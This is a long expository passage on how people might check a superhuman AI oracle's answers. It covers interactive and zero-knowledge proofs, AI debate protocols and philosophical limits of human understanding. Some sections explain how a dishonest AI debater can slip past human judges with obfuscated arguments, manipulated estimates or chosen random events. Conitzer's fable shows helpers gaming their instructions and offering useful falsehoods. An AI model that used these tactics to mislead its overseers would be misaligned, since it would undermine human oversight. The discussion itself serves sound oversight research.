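Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 10. It can't send 5X + 2, which gives 9, so it has to send another line, such as 6X + 2, which gives 2 + 8 = 10. Two different lines meet at most once, so the false line matches the true one for at most one of the 97 numbers the verifier might pick. At X = 10 the false line gives 62 instead of 52, and the prover has to defend another false total. It might send 20Y + 21, since 21 + 41 = 62. At Y = 4 this gives 101, which is 4 modulo 97, but the verifier finds that g(10, 4) is 61 and rejects the claim.

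In each of the two rounds, at most one random number would let the prover get away with a false total, so the checker accepts a false total with probability at most 2/97, or about 2%. Running the check three times with fresh random numbers reduces this probability to below one in 100,000.

Adding up four numbers directly would have been easier, but with 100 variables the sum has more than 10³⁰ terms, while the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of g. The same method can show that no workable timetable exists. A programmer can write the organiser's rules as a polynomial that equals 1 for every workable timetable and 0 for every other one, so that its sum is the number of workable timetables. If the prover can show that this sum is zero, using a large enough modulus, there are none.

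Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game like Go, played on a board of any size with a limit on the number of moves. Other researchers had already shown that interactive proofs with one prover work only for problems in PSPACE.

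The verifier's checks don't depend on how the prover found the total, so an answer to this kind of question is no harder to check if the machine reached it by reasoning that no person would recognise.

### Being convinced without learning why

The colour-blind man ends up sure that the balls differ, but he still can't tell which is red, and he couldn't sort another pair by himself. He has learnt only that his friend's claim is true. He knew each time whether he had swapped the balls, so he could have written down the whole conversation, including her correct answers, before it took place.

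Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff used this observation to define a zero-knowledge proof as one in which the verifier could have produced conversations just like the real ones without the prover's help. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson later showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, every claim with a quickly checkable certificate has a zero-knowledge proof. A mathematician could therefore convince a sceptic that a theorem has a formal proof of under a million steps without revealing any of the proof's ideas.

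These results show that people can check an oracle's answer without understanding why it is right, though nobody would want an oracle to hide its reasons on purpose. They also suggest a way to test whether a machine uses a concept alien to people. If it reports a difference between two samples that look identical to people, they can shuffle the samples and ask it which is which. If it keeps answering correctly, they can conclude that the difference is real without learning what it is.

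### Claims that depend on people or experiments

In the last step of the sum-check example, the verifier could calculate g(10, 4), even though x and y were only supposed to be 0 or 1, because g was a formula. Suppose instead that g recorded a lawyer's opinion of a contract, and x was 1 if the contract contained a certain clause and 0 if it didn't. The lawyer could judge the contract with or without the clause, but she couldn't give an opinion for x = 10, because that value doesn't describe any contract.

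Chen, Kalai and Xi point out in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that Shamir's theorem therefore fails for calculations that consult human judgment or some other outside source. Most questions people want to ask an oracle involve such calculations. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no method with a single prover can check all of them efficiently. For example, if a result depends on a million human judgments all being right, the verifier has to look at every judgment.

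Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the calculation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments change. The verifier can then check a random sample. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes anyway, and that taking the majority answer from several people can often achieve it. Their own example of a long legal contract fits this requirement less well, because one bad clause can make a contract worthless.

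Zero-knowledge proofs have a similar problem. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) consider a company whose AI has designed a drug. The company wants to convince a partner that the molecule passes every laboratory test without revealing its structure. A dishonest company could pick a molecule at random and claim it had passed, and the partner could catch the lie only by ordering tests on that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız prove that in general a partner who can catch cheating must be able to learn the secret. The problem disappears if the laboratory cryptographically signs each result, but then the partner has to trust the laboratory. Even a partner who obtains the structure learns only which molecule works, and may not know why.

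### Two provers who disagree

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding a second prover. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss. The researchers hope that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

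Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are actually 168. Bob asks her to split the total into the primes below 500 and the rest. The correct counts are 95 and 73, so if her two figures add up to 169, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, she splits that range in half, and after about ten rounds they are arguing over a single number, such as 871, which Alice has to call prime. The judge divides it by 13 and gets 67. After doing some addition and checking one number, he can be sure that Alice lied about the total.

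Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate, if both debaters play perfectly and the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question. Without debate, the judge can settle questions in P. A certificate from one system lets the judge settle questions in NP, and each further reply and counter-reply lets the judge settle questions that are apparently harder still. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result still holds when the calculation relies on human judgment, because the debate narrows to one small question that a person can answer.

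In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. For a calculation of a billion steps, Alice still has to write out every step, but the judge reads only about 30 binary digits to find the one Bob disputes and three more to check it.

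The judge may not need to know what the debaters are talking about either. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about "free functors", a term from an abstract branch of mathematics. Alice agrees that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but she denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never seen any of these terms can see that she has contradicted herself. People may therefore be able to check answers that use unfamiliar concepts, at least if they can follow the rules for using them. Irving and colleagues are less confident about concepts that experts use informally, with no rules that a judge could apply.

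### Flaws that nobody can find

These theorems assume that debaters can compute anything, but real debaters have limits that a liar can exploit. Beth Barnes and her collaborators found this when they tried debate with human debaters and judges. In their words, read out in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, a dishonest debater can often create arguments with a fatal error "where it is very hard to locate the error". They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

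*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) discusses another example with prime numbers. Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he picks a true one, the debate narrows to that claim and Alice wins. Even if he picks the false one, she divides that range into ten more, and he has to guess again.

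In this case Bob could show the judge the fast test. But a debater often won't have a second argument that people can follow, especially if it knows the answer from patterns it picked up in training. The judge then can't tell whether the argument he has contains no mistake or contains one that nobody can find.

One reply is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates of this kind in which the honest side can win even with limited computing power. An AI that wrote a program, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of it works. For some answers, the written argument might be far too long for the AI to produce.

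In prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, Alice breaks her claim into parts and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She earns a reward proportional to the estimate's error if she gets the direction right, and loses the same amount if she gets it wrong. They continue with that part, and at the end a person judges one small claim directly.

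For the 600-digit number, Bob says that each of the ten ranges has a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where it is either, so whichever range she chooses, his estimate is probably off by only ten percentage points, and by only one point in the next round. She gains almost nothing, even though his estimates add up to certainty that the number has a factor somewhere. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always make estimates that Alice can't exploit to her advantage on average, with computing power not too far above hers. But the bound on his work grows very fast with the number of parts. It includes a multiplier of 64 for two parts and of about a billion for ten.

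A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true argument. Suppose Alice has a correct proof with ten steps, all of them necessary. Bob says that each step has a 10% chance of being wrong and that one of them certainly is. His conclusion is completely wrong, but Alice can't show that any single estimate is off by more than ten percentage points. The rules therefore have to exclude delicate arguments, even true ones. Alice needs a stable argument, in which small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. If two-thirds of all the studies of a drug found that it worked, a majority would still support the drug even if a sixth of the studies turned out to be flawed.

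An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found the mistake, and a July 2026 revision corrected it. Under the corrected theorem, if the debaters know the answers to the parts and can arrange them into a stable argument, Alice answers almost all questions correctly in the game's equilibrium.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), strengthens this to a guarantee for each individual question, and makes honesty the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Its rules are also simpler. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too delicate, in which case she loses, or picks one of its parts at random. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, and that 50 would be enough to establish it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Each paper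 Bob picks has a better than one in four chance of exposing her, and ten picks would expose her about 95% of the time. If she cited only 50 papers, her argument would count as too delicate, because a single false one would be enough to ruin it and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do substantially better if their only access to human judgments is through queries. To do so, researchers would have to assume something about how people's judgments relate to one another.

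### Which real questions qualify

All these theorems require a question with a definite answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) excludes statements that have none. It notes that the debate theorems instead treat human judgments on the smallest questions as correct by definition. This lets the theorems cover questions of taste or law, but it also brings back the problem of the human simulator. When the thief leaves his picture in front of the vault's camera, an honest debater can say so, but it needs some evidence that people will judge correctly. If people are wrong about every piece of evidence they can examine, the debate will reliably reach their mistaken answer.

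The checker's careless mistakes matter too. Zhang and colleagues study a human verifier who accepts a claim after enough successful checks and rejects it at the first failure. Suppose a timetable breaks one in ten of the organiser's requirements. If the organiser checks 29 of them at random, she has less than a 5% chance of missing every problem. But if she also sees a problem where there is none once in a hundred checks, she will reject about a quarter of perfect timetables. Making more checks lets her catch more bad timetables but also makes her reject more good ones.

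If only one requirement in 200 fails, she would need about 600 random checks to be equally safe, so she might as well check the whole list. The sum-check verifier avoids this problem because the algebra makes a single lie cause errors at almost every point the verifier might pick. Timetables and most arguments in ordinary language don't have this property.

Mistakes by the judge do more damage if the judge's verdicts also train the debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) constructs cases in which a system makes at most ten mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, but a hundred wrong verdicts lead to about a thousand mistakes. In standard theories of learning from labelled examples, by contrast, the system's error rate eventually falls to about the rate of errors in the labels. Training can also fail to find a winning strategy for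 the honest side even when one exists. In some of the paper's cases, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating ones would do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

Finally, the prover must be able to do the computation its proof requires. With the best methods known in 2018, an honest Alice would need more steps to count the primes below a 60-digit number than any computer could carry out. Lechner and colleagues doubt that any AI will solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone those in PSPACE. They think a machine's advantage over people is more likely to come from facts it has learnt about the world, as when AlphaFold predicts the shapes of real proteins. The PSPACE theorems are therefore better evidence about how little the verifier needs than about which questions an actual oracle could answer.

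Mathematics comes closest to meeting all the conditions, because its questions are precise and a proof checker is as reliable on long proofs as on short ones. Proofs are too sensitive to small errors for prover-estimator debate, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest. Timetables, designs with exact specifications and the results of long calculations also qualify, if the specification describes what people want.

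Simulations qualify if each step is determined by the one before. If chance plays a part, as it does in most forecasts, a dishonest debater can choose random events that make each step look plausible but lead to a wildly improbable outcome. Irving and colleagues identified this problem but left it open.

Scientific questions with plenty of separate evidence, such as whether a drug works, fit the newer debate theorems fairly well, though people still have to carry out the studies and judge individual studies correctly. A question that depends on one decisive experiment fits badly, because the answer then depends on a single judgment. None of the theorems in this section helps answer whether the First World War would have broken out without the assassination at Sarajevo, since breaking that question into parts only produces smaller questions that nobody knows how to settle.

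## Arguments about whether some answers lie beyond human understanding

A verifier can become sure that a claim is true without learning why. People who want to apply an oracle's answer to new cases also need the reason, and philosophers disagree about whether humans can understand every reason.

An explanation might be out of reach because people can't form the concepts it needs, however much time and help they get, or because its steps are ordinary but take too long to follow. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for sixty years gets through about 2.6 billion words, and so could not finish a ten-billion-word explanation. Some arguments that seem to show people could never understand something show only that understanding it would take longer than a lifetime.

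### Minds with built-in limits

In the 1970s, the linguist Noam Chomsky divided open questions into problems, which people have some idea of how to investigate, and mysteries, which they understand no better than when the questions were first asked. He suggested that mysteries may stay that way because of how human minds are built. He compared this limit to that of rats, which can learn complicated mazes but could never learn one where the right path depends on prime numbers, because they can't form the idea of a prime.

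Chomsky expects people to have limits of this kind because their minds are biological too. In his view, a child learns a language quickly from scattered evidence because the child's mind considers only certain kinds of grammar. He suspects that people can likewise find good scientific theories from limited data because they consider only a narrow range of theories. Some true theories may lie outside that range.

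The philosopher Colin McGinn called this condition cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is closed to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp that property. A monkey might grasp a property that a rat can't, and a person might grasp one that a monkey can't.

McGinn's example of something people cannot understand is the link between the brain and consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains why its activity produces experience. People know their experiences through introspection, which gives them no information about the brain. They study the brain through their senses, which detect only objects in space, and he argues that any theory they invent to explain those observations will only add more physical concepts. Neither method can identify the property that connects the brain to experience, although a different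 kind of mind might find it unremarkable.

If McGinn is right, this limit holds in principle, and an oracle could state the correct theory without anyone understanding it. But his argument covers only one question, and it depends on a disputed claim about where concepts can come from. Chomsky's comparison with rats is broader but less conclusive, because rats' inability to grasp some ideas doesn't show that humans have a similar limit. It is also hard to tell a mystery from a problem that nobody has solved yet. Heredity, for example, was once deeply obscure, but students now learn its chemistry at school.

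### People as simple automata

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that the gap between people and a superintelligence is like the gap between a simple automaton and a more powerful one. An automaton is an idealised machine that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. The simplest kind, a finite automaton, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory.

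A finite automaton with ten states cannot always tell whether the brackets in a string match. Of the eleven strings made up of one to eleven opening brackets, at least two, say those with four and seven, must leave it in the same state. It then gives the same answer for both, whatever brackets follow. If it correctly accepts four opening brackets followed by four closing ones, it will wrongly accept seven followed by four. An automaton with more states fails in the same way on longer strings. A stronger automaton that can keep a stack of notes can match any number of brackets by adding a note for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket.

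The finite automaton is limited in principle because it can't write anything down. A person who loses count of the brackets can make pencil marks, and with enough paper and time she can carry out any procedure that a computer can. Yampolskiy concedes that people might belong to the same class as a superintelligence if they had infinite time. He claims that they will fail in practice because they hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. The comparison therefore supports a limit of time and memory rather than a limit in principle.

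His other arguments rely on a very strict standard, under which a decision is incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it. Suppose a network weighs a hundred facts about a loan applicant. An explanation that mentions only the two most important leaves out 98 that might have changed the result, while one that includes everything is just a copy of the network.

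To show that the problem is general, Yampolskiy points out that no method can shorten every string of digits without losing information, because there are fewer short strings than long ones. Fewer than one in 500 strings of 0s and 1s can be shortened by ten digits or more. But the strings that can't be shortened have no pattern, so no mind could explain them, whereas an oracle that answers new questions correctly has presumably found patterns.

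His own chess example shows why complete accuracy may be unnecessary. A program can justify giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. A player who follows those moves knows why the sacrifice works, even if she knows nothing about the calculations that found it. People usually want to know why an oracle's answer is true, and a full record of how the machine reached it wouldn't help them. In the loan case, however, the applicant wants to know how the machine made its decision.

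Some answers may have no short explanation. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and in some of these positions checkmate takes more than 500 moves. The best explanation anyone has for many of those moves is that an exhaustive search found them. If no better explanation exists, there is nothing more for a greater intelligence to understand.

Yampolskiy also suggests that people could never grasp an idea that required an IQ above 250, because nobody has scored so high. But IQ scores rank people against one another and don't measure how difficult an idea is. He then cites Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements can't be proved within a given formal system. That theorem applies to machines too, so it gives no reason to think a machine would have proofs that people couldn't follow.

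### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained.

Deutsch bases this on the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough memory and time, so a phone with enough of both could do any calculation a supercomputer can. Deutsch argues that minds are similar. If another mind could understand something people couldn't, its advantage would have to come from speed or memory, which people can extend with tools, or from some quality that no computer could have, which he regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

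Deutsch thinks rats and monkeys are a poor guide to human limits, because they don't create explanations at all. He thinks people do have this ability and that it arrived all at once, just as adding one instruction to a simple calculating machine can turn it into a universal computer.

If brains are a kind of computer, Deutsch has a good reply to the comparison with automata. But a person could run a program without understanding what it does. In a thought experiment published in 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The man gives sensible answers without understanding them. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's reasoning step by step on paper might not understand it either.

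Deutsch could reply that understanding is a kind of computation, so a universal machine can do it. That seems right if understanding is only computation, but it doesn't settle whether people can do it. A person understands something only if her own brain changes in the right way, and the theory of computation doesn't show that ordinary learning can produce every such change. Chomsky and McGinn think it can't. Universality shows that people could carry out any calculation in principle, but it doesn't rule out cognitive closure or make a ten-billion-word explanation any shorter.

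### Whether an untranslatable concept makes sense

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson questioned whether anyone could make sense of a wholly alien way of thinking. He equated having a conceptual scheme, or way of dividing up the world, with having a language, and he took two languages to share a scheme if people could translate one into the other. A completely different scheme would then be a language whose sentences were largely true but untranslatable.

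Suppose explorers meet creatures that make complicated noises. To show that the noises are a language, the explorers have to work out what some of them mean, perhaps by noticing that the creatures make one noise whenever it starts to rain. Working out meanings is already translation, so if every attempt at translation fails, the explorers have no grounds for saying the creatures are speaking. Davidson also argued that nobody can explain what makes a sentence in another language true without stating the conditions in their own language, so the idea of true but untranslatable sentences has no clear content.

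Davidson then considered schemes that are only partly untranslatable. An interpreter has to assume that the creatures she is interpreting are right about most things, because otherwise she couldn't match their noises to the world. Once she understands most of what they say, she can attribute the remaining puzzles to strange concepts or to strange beliefs, and he thought no evidence would clearly decide between the two.

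Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with an imagined population whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They have a language and know many truths, but they can't understand general relativity. If one of them used Davidson's argument to conclude that nothing lay beyond their concepts, he would be wrong. Ordinary adults who accept the argument might be making the same mistake. The example also shows that translation sometimes works in only one direction, because a physicist could express everything the nine-year-olds say, but they couldn't express everything she says.

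Nagel convincingly answers the claim that human concepts must be able to capture everything. Davidson's argument is stronger against the idea of a machine whose thinking is entirely alien. But people could have trouble with an oracle even if they understood nearly everything it told them, because they might need the part they couldn't understand.

### Counting alien concepts

Researchers have more recently asked whether neural networks contain such concepts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the concepts a machine can use with the concepts people can understand. Some of the machine's concepts may fall outside the human set only because nobody has explained them yet. The paper calls a concept alien if it can't be translated into human terms and it affects the machine's calculations.

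They conjecture that few or none of these concepts are vital to a machine's behaviour, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In the strong version, people could in principle understand everything important to the behaviour of certain kinds of intelligence, and in the weak version, most of it. Both versions allow people memory aids, other tools and as much time as they need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi model the principle on Deutsch's universality but offer no argument that it is true. They also leave open which kinds of intelligence it covers, because they haven't yet defined the "explanatory complexity class" those intelligences are supposed to belong to.

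They argue that researchers who try to explain what happens inside networks need at least the weak version to be true. The weak version might not be enough for an oracle. Suppose people could understand the concepts behind 99% of its answers, and the other 1% were cures for otherwise untreatable diseases. The weak version would be true, but people still wouldn't understand the answers they most wanted.

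Pierucci and colleagues approach alien concepts by counting the possible properties of a network's internal states. A network's internal state at any moment is a list of numbers, and a property divides the possible states into those that have it and those that don't. Each state can fall on either side of the division, so three possible states give eight properties, and N states give 2^N.

This number soon becomes far larger than the number of short descriptions. Ten switches, each on or off, have 1,024 possible states and therefore 2^1,024 properties, a number with 309 digits. There are only about 10^143 strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space, so almost none of the properties has a description that short. A couple of hundred characters would be enough to describe any property of ten switches, but most properties of 40 switches would need descriptions so long that reading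 one for eight hours a day would take almost 900 years.

If the number of states is infinite, some properties have no finite description. We can list every possible description, shortest first, and match each one with a different state. We can then define a new property that each matched state has exactly when its description doesn't apply to it. The new property disagrees with each description about at least one state, so nothing on the list describes it. The mathematician Georg Cantor invented this method in the nineteenth century.

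Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a network running on one has a finite number of states. Every property of those states can be described, even if the description is just a list of the states that have it. For real networks, the argument shows only that most properties would take too long to describe.

It also does not show that any trained model uses such a property, as Pierucci and colleagues grant. Almost all of the properties are arbitrary divisions of the states, like a random list of telephone numbers. Pierucci and colleagues count a property as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and plays a part in the network's calculations. Experiments are needed to find out which properties do both.

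The counting argument also concerns whether a property can be described, not whether people could understand the description. A network is a finite object, so a copy of it, with instructions for running it, exactly describes any distinction that part of it responds to. No real network could therefore use a property that had no finite description. People might still lack a description they could understand, but counting the possible strings of letters can't show whether they do.

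### Locating a concept without interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues' more useful idea is to separate locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers locate a representation when they can say where it is in the network, when it becomes active and what happens if they change it. They interpret it when they can say what it means in human terms. They might be able to locate a representation without being able to interpret it.

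The search would begin with a pattern that recurs across many inputs. Researchers would strengthen or suppress it and compare the effects with those of random changes of the same size. They would then repeat the test on new data, with the procedure fixed in advance, because anyone who searches through enough patterns will find a few that seem to matter by chance. They would look for a meaning in the pattern only after these tests.

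It is hard to tell what such a pattern represents, or whether it represents anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three conditions for a pattern to represent a feature of the input. The pattern must carry information about the feature, the network must use that information, and researchers must be able to insert the pattern and make the network treat an input as having the feature when it doesn't. To test these conditions, researchers need to know which feature they are looking for. With an alien concept, they would have only a list of inputs that activate the pattern and a record of its effects.

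People can sometimes use a pattern without interpreting it, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it reduces pain. Suppose an oracle predicts which patients will respond to a drug, and researchers trace its predictions to a single pattern. They could turn the pattern into a hospital test and compare its results with which patients recovered. But without knowing what the test measured, doctors would find it hard to predict when it would stop working.

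No experiment of this kind could prove that a concept was untranslatable. If every label fails, researchers may not have tried the right one, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that a pattern with clear effects may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning. The familiar concepts that researchers have found inside models are also weak evidence that alien ones are rare, because most methods begin with a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and look for a pattern that matches it. Measuring how similar networks' representations are wouldn't settle the question either, because two networks could share a concept that people lack.

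### New words for machine concepts

People often learn concepts they had no words for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that people and machines should invent new words for each other's concepts. They assume that even concepts that seem shared may differ. Researchers once found a unit in a network that was active for positive reviews and called it a "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded them that the machine's concept might not quite match the human one.

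Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words might be combined to describe any concept. A critic might object that new words are therefore unnecessary, but they point out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. A short word also combines with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This answers the problem of length, because a concept whose full description fills a book becomes manageable once people have a name for it and can build on it.

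The researchers create a word by adding an entry to a language model's vocabulary, with its own list of numbers. They then collect requests that contain the word, each paired with a better and a worse response, and train the word's numbers to make the better responses more likely. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before if nobody uses the word.

Two of the three experiments used new words to teach human concepts to Gemma, a language model from Google. One word made Gemma much more likely to write responses of a requested length, and another made its responses more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 without the second word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance of finding a randomly chosen number was only about 20%. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten guesses. With the second word in the request, Gemma's chance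 rose steeply.

In the third experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tried to convey a concept from the machine to people by training a word to stand for whatever Gemma considered good. Gemma wrote several responses to each request and scored them, and the word was trained on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave one in rich, effusive language. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. On average, Gemma scored responses of the first kind 3.8 out of 5 and responses of the second kind 3.2.

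The difference suggests that Gemma could combine the new word with "extremely" and "not", although its training included no examples of the word used that way. But the difference is small, and Gemma itself did the scoring. The experiment also didn't test whether people learned anything new. "Responses that Gemma rates highly" is an ordinary description, and a reader could have discovered from the scores that Gemma rates effusive recipes highly. A study of chess grandmasters tested more directly whether people can learn a machine's concepts.

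In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, and asked models to explain them. One model described the word for incorrect answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, the researchers put them into a model's instructions and measured whether they produced the same behaviour as the words.

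This is a sensible test of whether a description works on a machine, but it doesn't show that the description would help a person. The researchers also found "machine-only synonyms", words that people see as unrelated but that have similar effects on a model. An oracle could therefore offer a translation that passes the test without helping its readers understand.

New words are most useful for concepts that people could learn with some help. Hewitt and colleagues make this a condition of success and warn that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it. Their experiments therefore don't bear on McGinn's claim that human minds can't grasp the property that links brains to consciousness. If he is right, people could name the property and use the name in sentences without understanding it.

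### Helpers who must think like ants

If some useful concepts are beyond people, a machine kept within human concepts can't use them. Conitzer illustrates this limitation in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a story told through the memoirs of humans whom ants have somehow made their servants. The ants stand for people and the humans for superintelligent machines.

In the first memoir, the humans do only jobs that ants can understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. They never study science, so when a disease strikes, they don't know what to do. In another, they may study in their free time and they identify the fungus that is killing the ants, but they have to keep doing the same jobs. In a third, they may act on what they have learned, as long as ants could recognise the action. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not develop an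 antifungal drug because the ants couldn't understand one, and many colonies collapse.

One memoir describes humans who serve as an oracle for ants. The humans may study whatever they like, but they can help only by giving information. They tell the ants where to find food and where predators are, though knowing where a predator is doesn't always save an ant. They can't explain infectious disease to the ants, so a fungal infection spreads.

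Giving the humans more freedom also has dangers. In another memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the colonies to kill them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants couldn't have forbidden this in advance, because they have no concept of an anteater farm. Confining the humans to ant concepts is a clumsy way to prevent such things, and Conitzer doubts it would always work.

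The analogy assumes that machines will be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Deutsch would reject this, because people can explain things and ants can't. Conitzer allows that people might eventually learn to understand everything important without altering their brains, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it. As some evidence against it, he notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. That evidence is mixed, though, because the same physicists can state the theory precisely, teach it and use it to design lasers, so their position is very different from that of an ant faced with a fungus.

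The humans in the story could also have done more with concepts the ants already had. They could have reported a predator wherever there was an infected ant, and the colony would have kept away. The report would be false but useful, like a parent's simple story about where babies come from. But the ants couldn't tell a useful falsehood from a harmful one. Yampolskiy worries about the same problem for people who get used to accepting a machine's answers without explanations.

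Even if people can't understand some explanations, they have an advantage over the ants because they can follow written instructions for things they don't understand. An oracle could give them a recipe for an antifungal drug, and they could make the drug, try it on a few colonies and count the survivors. If it worked, they would still have to go back to the oracle when the next fungus arrived.

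## Experiments with game-playing programs that surpass people

Chess and Go programs already play far better than people do. Players compare strength using Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player will win. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has passed 3,900, while the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A player rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

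When a champion and a machine play a game differently, a match between them can also show whose approach is better, and the result doesn't depend on what anyone believed beforehand. Researchers can therefore study what a superhuman system has learned, how it learned it and whether people can learn from it, without having to trust the system or their own judgement.

### Learning from people and learning from the game

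AlphaGo learned first from human games but was not confined to the moves people would play. Its developers at DeepMind trained a network to predict the moves of strong players, then improved it by having it play against itself. In its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, even though it estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. A program that only copied people would almost certainly have played something else. AlphaGo chose the move because it also searched ahead and estimated which moves led to wins.

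Learning from human games might have held AlphaGo back. In 2017, AlphaGo Master, a later version of the program, beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, by three games to none. A few months later, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

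That match doesn't show exactly how much human data hurts a program's play, because the programs differed in other ways, such as AlphaGo Master's use of board features that people had chosen. For a closer comparison, DeepMind's researchers trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but AlphaGo Zero was playing better than it within a day of training. A network can get better at predicting people by learning their mistakes, which doesn't help it win.

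AlphaGo Zero had two advantages that few oracles would have. It could easily play millions of practice games, and it could use the rules of Go to determine with certainty who had won each one. A program that taught itself medicine in the same way would need a simulated human body accurate enough to show which patients recovered. AlphaGo Zero therefore supports Silver and Sutton's prediction about learning from experience mainly in subjects where experience is easy to generate and the score is reliable, such as mathematics with a proof checker.

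### A crowd of weak players

A program that only copies people can sometimes outplay everyone it copies. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on written records of chess games from the website Lichess. The players in those games were rated up to 1000 for one network, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. The networks learned only to predict the next symbol in the record, without being given the rules, shown a board or rewarded for winning. Yet the networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 can expect to score about 95% against one rated 1000.

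This depended on how the networks chose their moves. A network gives each possible move a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors the more probable moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move about as often as the people in its data would. Near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move.

Suppose ten players face the same position. Four find the winning move, and the other six make six different mistakes. A network that copies them plays the winning move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, but every time at a temperature near zero, because the winning move is the players' most common choice. This works even if the players are weak, as long as their mistakes are scattered.

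Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, a network that copies people at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. They also prove that lowering the temperature lets the network beat the best player in some cases, such as when it copies a single player who would be perfect except for random slips, or a group whose members are each good at a different kind of position and guess in the rest. The group case suggests how an oracle trained on human writing could outperform every individual expert without having any new ideas, by answering chemistry questions like a chemist and genetics questions like a geneticist.

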